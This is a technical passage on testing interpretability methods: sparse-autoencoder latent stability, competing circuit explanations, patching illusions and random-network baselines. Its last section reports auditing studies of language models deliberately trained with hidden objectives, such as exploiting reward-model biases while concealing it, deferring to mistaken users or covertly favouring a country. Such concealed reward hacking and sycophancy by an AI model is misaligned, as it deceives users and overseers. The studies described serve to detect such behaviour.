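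Random directions almost never reach this threshold. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers. Among 16,384 random directions in that space, the closest one to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49). A higher threshold gives fewer matches, so a recurrence rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

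In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether matched latents also behave alike. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths for each token, on the language model Pythia-70M. Matched latents were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-closest latent, the correlation was 0.03 or less. So latents that matched at 0.7 in these SAEs were usually real counterparts.

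### Two recurrence rates

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Only about 30% of latents recurred in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama-3-8B (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), compared with 42% in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

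Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match, which averaged about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

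An important reason for the difference between 30% and 75% is that Paulo and Belrose defined a match more strictly. They counted a latent as matched only if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used only the decoder. The Llama SAEs also had eight times as many latents and were trained on a different part of a much larger model. Averaging over 96 SAEs does not explain the difference, because the mean reappearance rate is also the share of latents that would match in a typical pair.

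*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is an average correlation between paired latents, not the share of latents that recurred.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the stable and unstable latents contribute by setting randomly chosen latents of each kind to zero, always four times as many unstable as stable ones. Stable latents were active about 2.4 times as often, so the unstable group was still more active in total. Removing the stable latents nevertheless did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Unstable latents often responded to word fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to".

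In all these seed comparisons, the SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect this makes latents easier to match, so the rates might fall if researchers shuffled the data differently for each run.

### One plane, two sets of axes

A latent can fail to recur even when two SAEs have found the same structure. Suppose that part of a network's activation varies within a plane, and that the activations are spread evenly in every direction around the centre. One SAE has four latents for this plane, pointing east, north, west and south. Another has four latents pointing northeast, northwest, southwest and southeast. Both can rebuild any point with at most two active latents. For example, the first SAE rebuilds the point (3, 1) from its east and north latents:

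$$(3,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1)$$

The second rebuilds it from northeast and southeast:

$$(3,1) \approx 2.83\,(0.71,\,0.71) + 1.41\,(0.71,\,-0.71)$$

The penalty on strengths is also the same for both SAEs when averaged around the plane, so the training objective doesn't favour one set of axes over another. The random starting values can determine which set an SAE learns.

Every latent in the second SAE is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the first, a cosine similarity of about 0.707. All four would therefore count as recurring at a threshold of 0.70, but none would at 0.75. The plane is identical in both SAEs and contains all of each latent's squared length, whereas the closest single latent in the other SAE accounts for only half. In a four-dimensional region, the closest match could have a similarity as low as 0.5, so the individual latents could fail the usual threshold even though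 the region recurred perfectly.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also described other SAEs' unstable latents well. However, the shared region is large. The unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, measured by effective rank, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace contains about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction, so considerable overlap is unavoidable.

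Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. A shared plane is therefore enough to make latents unstable, although they do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real network.

Lim and colleagues argue against applying this explanation too broadly. They found that matched latents tended to be active on the same tokens, and that this agreement was highest where the most latents point in similar directions. If matches were just nearby directions in a shared region, agreement should be especially poor there. Latents with close neighbours in their own SAE were also more likely to recur. But the activity test covered only latents that had a match, so it does not show whether the unmatched ones are different axes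 for the same region.

### Changing the number of latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes, including eight trained on GPT-2 activations with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose decoder cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above that threshold tended to increase it, because the combined SAE reconstructed the same information twice.

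Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than at other times, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. The smaller SAE had apparently failed to capture something in the network, so its lack of a "make sure" latent was no reason to call the larger SAE's latent an artifact.

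A larger SAE can also lose latents that a smaller one has. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" latent. The training objective favours the second solution because it needs fewer active latents. The larger SAE then has no "blue" latent, although the network still represents blue.

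To look for such combinations in a real SAE, they trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its training favoured combinations of a few parts, so the network itself may not represent Einstein as a combination of these parts.

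The effect of dictionary size on seed stability varies between networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share that was unstable across seeds fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Recurrence also depends on how many latents are active at a time. When 64 were active, 64% of Lim and colleagues' latents recurred in both other seeds, but only 3% did when 256 were active, partly because most latents were never active. Among the latents that were ever active, about 16% recurred.

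An SAE whose latents recur more often can still be less accurate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 81% of latents were stable in an older type of SAE that penalises the sum of latent strengths, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. But the older type explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

The formula an encoder uses to compute a latent's strength can change which concepts have their own latent. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared ordinary encoders with encoders that score activations by cosine similarity. Reconstruction was almost identical, but accuracy at detecting a labelled concept from one latent was 0.67 with ordinary encoders and 0.81 with cosine similarity. If a concept has its own latent in only one of these SAEs, the encoder formula may be the cause.

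### Weight penalties and training data

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make latents recur more often by adding a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among latents that survived training, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of recurrence across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

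However, with 40 latents active at a time, the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents usable. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from reducing the dictionary size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents and comparing the two would test this.

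The match rate in their SAEs also depends on the definition of a match. With the penalty, about half of the surviving latents matched on the decoder alone, but only about 35% met the strict definition.

Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents matched on the decoder, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% with the same model and layer. But Lim and colleagues used half as many latents, and the length of training may also have contributed. Of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

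Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the amount of data directly. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE, the results were:

| Activations used in training | Encoder and decoder lead to the same counterpart | Strict match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
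| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million SAE, and at 25 million it was closer. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately before its individual latents have settled. Having the same counterpart is also weak evidence of having the same meaning. In one such pair with low similarity, a latent for the word "average" in statistical text matched one for mathematical formatting.

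The SAEs in this comparison probably shared their random starting values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting values were unrelated. The matches may therefore reflect the shared starting values as well as the network. Paulo and Belrose warn of the same problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its makers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

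### Agreement with other methods

Retraining an SAE with another seed or dictionary size cannot remove a fault that all SAEs share. Testing for a fault in the sparsity assumption, for example, requires a method that does not rely on it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared SAE latents with the results of two such methods, in a network trained on data from a neutrino detector. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, recovered a structure related to brightness and data quality that the SAE had also found. PCA does not favour sparse combinations, so the SAE's sparsity is unlikely to explain this structure.

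The other method was a supervised probe, which learns from labelled examples and can use the whole activation. It predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE latent passed the tests for this property. The activations therefore contained the information, whether or not the network uses it, but the SAE had no latent dedicated to it.

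Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they learn to predict a feedforward block's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the recurring latents corresponded to individual neurons in the block. Wider transcoders added few new recurring latents.

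The match with neurons is better evidence than agreement between two transcoders, because the neurons belong to the network and do not depend on the transcoder's seed. But a latent that copies a neuron may also copy the neuron's mixture of unrelated concepts.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained SAEs on several different models and checked whether inputs that were close together in one model were also close together in another. Agreement was usually higher for the SAE latents than for the original activations, particularly between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. This suggests that the models share some structure, but the test compared groups of inputs, so it doesn't show whether a particular latent recurs. The matching inputs and the use of the same kind of SAE on every model could also have contributed to the agreement.

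| Compared with an ordinary SAE | What the methods share | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with another seed | The network, data, training objective and usually data order | Random starting values |
| Transcoder | A preference for few active latents, random starting values | What it learns to predict |
| PCA | The activations, and the use of fixed directions | No preference for sparsity, no random start |
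| Supervised probe | The activations, and usually the use of a fixed direction | Labels chosen by people, no preference for sparsity |
| SAE on another network | The type of SAE and often the inputs | The network |

### Recurring artifacts and unrepeated features

A latent can recur in every run and still be an artifact. For example, the training objective may favour a "blue square" latent whatever the seed, even if the network represents only blue and square as separate features. Because all the runs may share a fault like this, recurrence is limited evidence however many seeds researchers try, as was the Greenwich schoolboys' agreement about Allen's Canal.

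Recurrence depends on training more than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. Stable latents in the trained GPT-2 are therefore unlikely to come from the SAE method and the text alone. They could still be the SAE's combinations of several things the network learned separately.

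Recurring latents also need to have the same effect on the network. Lim and colleagues point out that two latents can be active on the same tokens but have different causal effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removed matched latents and compared how the output changed. In DINOv2, an image network, more matched pairs had similar effects at layer 11 than at layer 6.

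A latent that appears in only one run may still correspond to a real feature. If a network has more features than an SAE has latents, each training run may learn a different subset of them. A feature with a 30% chance of getting a latent in any one run would be missing from both of the next two runs 49% of the time. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for interpretability, but its similarity to its paired latent in the other SAE was only 0.10. Neither the high score nor the missing counterpart establishes whether the network uses this property.

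Gerasimov and colleagues found another sign that unstable latents can be useful. They built new SAEs from latents that had recurred often, then trained those SAEs briefly. Some latents moved towards directions that recurred less often, apparently because those directions improved reconstruction.

When a latent has no match in another SAE, an investigator can check whether several of that SAE's latents together reproduce its direction and activity. If so, the two SAEs probably divide the same region differently. Otherwise, the investigator can try longer training, more latents and a supervised probe for the property. A latent that still has no counterpart, and whose removal barely changes the network's output, is much more likely to be an artifact than one that merely failed to appear with a second seed.

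## Testing circuits against rival circuits and random networks

Intervening on a network gives stronger evidence than observing when a latent is active. But several incompatible circuits can pass the same test, and some methods give near-perfect scores even on networks with random weights. A claimed circuit therefore needs to do better than other circuits in the same network, and better than any circuit the same search finds in a network with random weights.

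### Removing and replacing components

Researchers interfere with a network mainly by ablation, which removes a component (usually by setting its output to zero), and by patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activation overwritten by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

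Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating or patching everything outside it and checking whether the circuit alone behaves like the full network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a task where the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose a year after 1973. For patching, they change 1973 to 1901, which removes the need for a late year but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

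Zeroing a component removes everything it contributes, including what every sentence needs, so a good circuit may fail the test because the researcher has broken something unrelated in the network. Patching removes only what differs between the two sentences, so a circuit can pass while relying on components outside it for everything the sentences share.

### Two circuits for one logic gate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which different circuits pass the same test. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1 (an OR gate), so it always equals X.

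If a researcher ablates A, the output stays correct because B still works, and the same is true the other way round. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, which would be a false dismissal of both. Someone who tested circuits by running them alone would find three that work. To tell them apart, the researcher can set X to 0 and force one of the units to 1:

| Circuit | Reproduces normal behaviour | Predicted output if A is forced to 1 | Predicted output if B is forced to 1 |
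|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | No | 0 | 0 |

The real network outputs 1 in both cases, so only the circuit with both units predicts it correctly. Choosing the smallest circuit would have ruled this one out and left a tie between the other two.

This network has only two units, so it is easy to see which to force. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only for certain inputs, and researchers may not know it exists.

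### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how common this problem is. They used the statistical term *identifiable* for an explanation that is the only one to meet the chosen criteria. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

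They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which copy a value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

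Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used most of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

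These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a neuron has three distinguishable levels. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0 and highest when they differ. A researcher who must label the neuron as a yes-or-no gate can split the levels in either of two places. Separating the lowest level from the other two makes the neuron a gate for "not both", and separating the highest makes it XOR itself. Reporting all three levels would avoid the choice. Other labels differ only for combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

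XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is little data to rule out candidate circuits. They therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone. Each of these also works when combined with the complete earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many.

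Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They suggest either accepting several explanations that are useful for prediction and control or adopting stricter criteria. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

### Real circuits against random ones

A language model contains too many circuits to list, so researchers can compare a claimed circuit with a random sample. Shi and colleagues did this in 2024 for six circuits, two that programmers had built into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones. They also set three demanding tests. First, the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the individual examples. Second, when the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated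 to that of the full model. Third, every connection in the circuit should matter more than those on a randomly added path.

Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the second and third, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third. Two well-known circuits in GPT-2 failed all three. One handles the task about years, and the other handles indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

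However, all four were much better than chance. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether each claimed circuit matched the full model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of random circuits would. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for indirect objects, with little effect on how closely they matched the model.

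The method of removing a circuit can change the result. For both GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues found that patching every connection in the model did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit, especially with patching, because the result can depend on the altered sentences.

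### Random networks as rival explanations

A circuit can outperform random circuits in its own network and still reflect the search method more than anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the general problem using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations. Several directions in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict whether it was.

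Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and missing corrections belong only to the first, estimation error. This kind also includes results that vary with the seed or dataset. The second is misspecification, when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The third is non-identifiability, as with the OR gate. The fourth is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, as when they treat information that a classifier can read as something the network computes. More data can reduce estimation error, but it will not help researchers choose between two circuits that make the same predictions on every test in use.

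The paper proposes testing findings against explicit alternative computations. The researcher applies the whole method to $B$ random versions of the network and counts the number, $k$, that score at least as well as the real one. The probability of such a result under the alternative is estimated as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, a real network that beats them all has a p-value of $1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold.

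The researchers tried this with classifiers trained on BERT's activations, using 100 random versions of BERT. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, since random layers preserve much of the information in the words, as they did in the SAE baselines.

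Besides randomising all of a network's weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters. They can also use a copy of the network from early in training to test whether the finding appears before the ability it is supposed to explain.

A circuit would usually be scored on how well it reproduces the behaviour of the network that contains it. A random network may produce nearly the same output for every input, which almost any circuit can reproduce. The researcher should therefore check that each random network's output varies enough across inputs for the comparison to be meaningful.

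### Alignments that do the computing

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, in which researchers claim that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Because the algorithm's variables may be spread over many neurons, researchers train an alignment map that rearranges an activation so that each variable has its own set of numbers. They then swap those numbers between two runs, reverse the map and let the network continue.

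Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

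The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of this kind, using the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, alignment was perfect for models of every size with random weights, even on examples held out of the map's training. Alignment was lower for the trained versions of the two smallest models, although neither had learned the task.

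If a map scores nearly 100% on both trained and random networks, its score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little help in telling the two apart. Scores from linear maps did separate trained networks from random ones. In the largest model, linear alignment became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

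But a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and there is evidence that networks store some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A reasonable compromise is to report scores for maps of several complexities, on both trained and random networks, and treat only the gap between the trained and random scores as evidence of learning.

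### Patching a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch one direction within a component, rather than the whole component, to try to isolate a single feature. Makelov and colleagues showed that even this linear method can mislead, because the patch can change the output as expected by switching on a pathway that the network was not using.

Suppose that a component's activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the output but is 0 for both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. A researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The activations' components along this direction are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times the direction to B's activation:

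$$(-1,0) + 1.41\,(0.71,\,0.71) \approx (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had for neither prompt, and the output changes. The diagonal seems to be where the network stores the difference between the prompts, because it combines a number that carries this information with one that affects the output. Patching the whole component would replace B's activation with A's, (1, 0), and leave the output unchanged.

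Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in the indirect-object task. A direction in one feedforward block seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They did not reject the method altogether, because a direction they found elsewhere in the network passed further checks and seemed to encode the position correctly. They considered the method less prone to the illusion in the main channel between layers.

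Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). According to Méloux and colleagues' summary, one objection was that the disputed explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Wu and colleagues also argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it would include some explanations that seem perfectly good.

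The second objection has some merit. In GPT-2's smallest version, a feedforward block computes 3,072 internal numbers but passes only 768 to the rest of the network. At least three-quarters of the independent directions inside the block therefore have no effect on anything later. A typical direction has about three-quarters of its squared length in this disconnected part, so having a disconnected part cannot by itself make a direction illusory. A better test is to remove that part and patch again. In the example above, this leaves the direction (0, 1), on which the two prompts do not differ, so the patch has no effect.

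The first objection is right about control, because the patch does change the output, and someone who only wants to steer the model may not care how. But that change does not show how the network normally works. Someone who reports that the network ordinarily uses this direction is attributing a real effect to the wrong cause.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, trace a circuit through a substitute for the network. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their substitute used a type of transcoder to imitate the model's feedforward blocks with sparse latents. For a given prompt, the graph shows how strongly the active latents influence one another and the output.

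The substitute is not exact, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it got wrong as error terms. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens it draws information from. The substitute then gives the same output as the original, but only because the researchers built it to. The error terms appear in the graph as causes with no causes of their own. The graph also leaves out why the model attended to some tokens and not others.

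The researchers intervened on the original model to check that a graph described it and not only the substitute. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas through latents for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that information about the state affects the answer, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way. The result does not show that the graph is complete, and the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

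The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Readers therefore mostly see the successes. A more demanding test would be to choose the prompts in advance, train a second transcoder with another seed, and check whether the two graphs predict the same intervention effects. Training a transcoder on a random network would show how often the procedure produces a convincing graph from a network that has learned nothing.

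### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that could sink the claim, and leave the search for rival explanations until later:

1. Run the circuit alone on new examples, once with everything else set to zero and once with patching. If it fails both ways, it probably lacks something essential. If it fails only one way, the result depends on the method of removal.
2. Compare it with random circuits of the same size. If many do as well, the behaviour is too easy to reproduce for the match to count as evidence.
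3. Repeat the whole search on random versions of the network. If the search finds equally good circuits there, the fit is not evidence that training created the circuit.
4. Remove the circuit from the trained network. If the behaviour survives, there is probably a backup pathway, and the researcher should search what remains for a second circuit. If one turns up, the original may still be real, but it is not the only circuit for the behaviour.
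5. Force components to values for which the rival circuits predict different outputs. If the network contradicts a circuit's prediction, that circuit is incomplete or the researcher has misunderstood one of its steps.
6. If the claim concerns a direction inside a component, patch the whole component, then patch the direction without its disconnected part. If only the original patch works, it has probably activated a dormant pathway.

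## Testing interpretability tools where the answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features or circuits, so nobody can count how many a tool has missed. Researchers therefore also test their tools on cases where they know the answer because they put it in themselves, much as physicists added pulses to the cylinders they used to check Weber's claim.

Researchers can make artificial activations by adding up directions they chose, or build a small network around a circuit they designed. They can also train a language model to have a secret habit and ask investigators to find it. The artificial activations are the least realistic but give the most exact answer, because the researcher knows every feature in them. Someone who trains a language model to flatter its users knows how it will behave but doesn't know which components produce the flattery.

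### Recovering invented features

Korznikov and colleagues gave each of 3,200 invented features a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. To make an activation, they switched on a random set of features, about 20 on average, and added up their directions at slightly varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. With a real network, nobody knows the right values for these settings.

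The designs limit the number of active latents in different ways. TopK always keeps 20 per activation. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so one activation might use 25 and another 15. JumpReLU learns thresholds that a latent must pass, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity to them above 0.8.

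Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies uneven, as they seem to be in real networks. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not show which design was better.

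The SAEs found almost exclusively the commonest features, which explains how they could miss so many and still reconstruct well. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten, so the commonest 9% of features supply about

$$1 - 10^{-0.09 \times 4.3} \approx 59\%$$

of all the occasions on which any feature is active. An SAE that learned only those would already have most of what it needs for a good reconstruction. This is bad news for anyone looking for a rare feature.

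TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, versions of TopK with frozen random parts scored close to the fully trained version, and the same was true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified data, but that doesn't follow, because they had argued that these same scores cannot show whether an SAE has found true features. TopK might recover more of Gemma's features than the other designs without scoring any better.

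They also argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their data may have had unrealistically many active features, with one for every five dimensions. Their own SAEs for Gemma had one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. If real activations are that sparse, they could be easier to decompose in this respect.

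### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can set the weights of a small network by hand so that particular components carry out particular steps. They can also train a network while penalising it whenever a chosen component fails to carry its assigned value. Either way, they can compare the connections that a circuit-finding method reports with the ones they built in.

Overall accuracy can mislead here, because most connections in a network lie outside any one circuit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 connections are in the planted circuit, and a method reports 36, of which 18 are in the circuit. It has classified 98% of the connections correctly, but half of those it reported are false. A method that reported nothing would also be 98% correct. The researcher should therefore report both the share of the circuit's connections that the method found and the share of its reported connections that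 are in the circuit.

Researchers can also use known circuits to check the tests themselves. Shi and colleagues ran their three demanding tests on two built-in circuits, and both passed, which makes the failures of the two GPT-2 circuits more informative. But a hand-built circuit probably has fewer backup pathways than a learned one, so a method that works on it may still fail on a real language model.

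### Finding a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic described a blind auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model that the company's researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It tailored its answers to these biases and concealed this. Three teams found the objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and a team that has been told the answer cannot play again.

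In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One version defers to users who are wrong, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every tool.

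Ten guesses are generous, since an agent that lists common faults of chatbots will sometimes be right by luck. But the agent had ten guesses in every condition, so the fair measure of a tool is how much it adds to chat alone:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
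| Forcing the start of an answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the network's internals. One is text completion, in which the agent gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. This tool alone did not raise the success rate, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs. It helped greatly once a second language model wrote a variety of prompts and tried them all. A comparison between two tools can therefore depend on how well each one is set up for the agent.

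SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into predicted words, gave little benefit on any type of model. SAEs did help in one case, where the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an example and had used the same model while tuning their tools, so it probably overstates the SAE's benefit. Two of the tools with automatic prompts did better, finding the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

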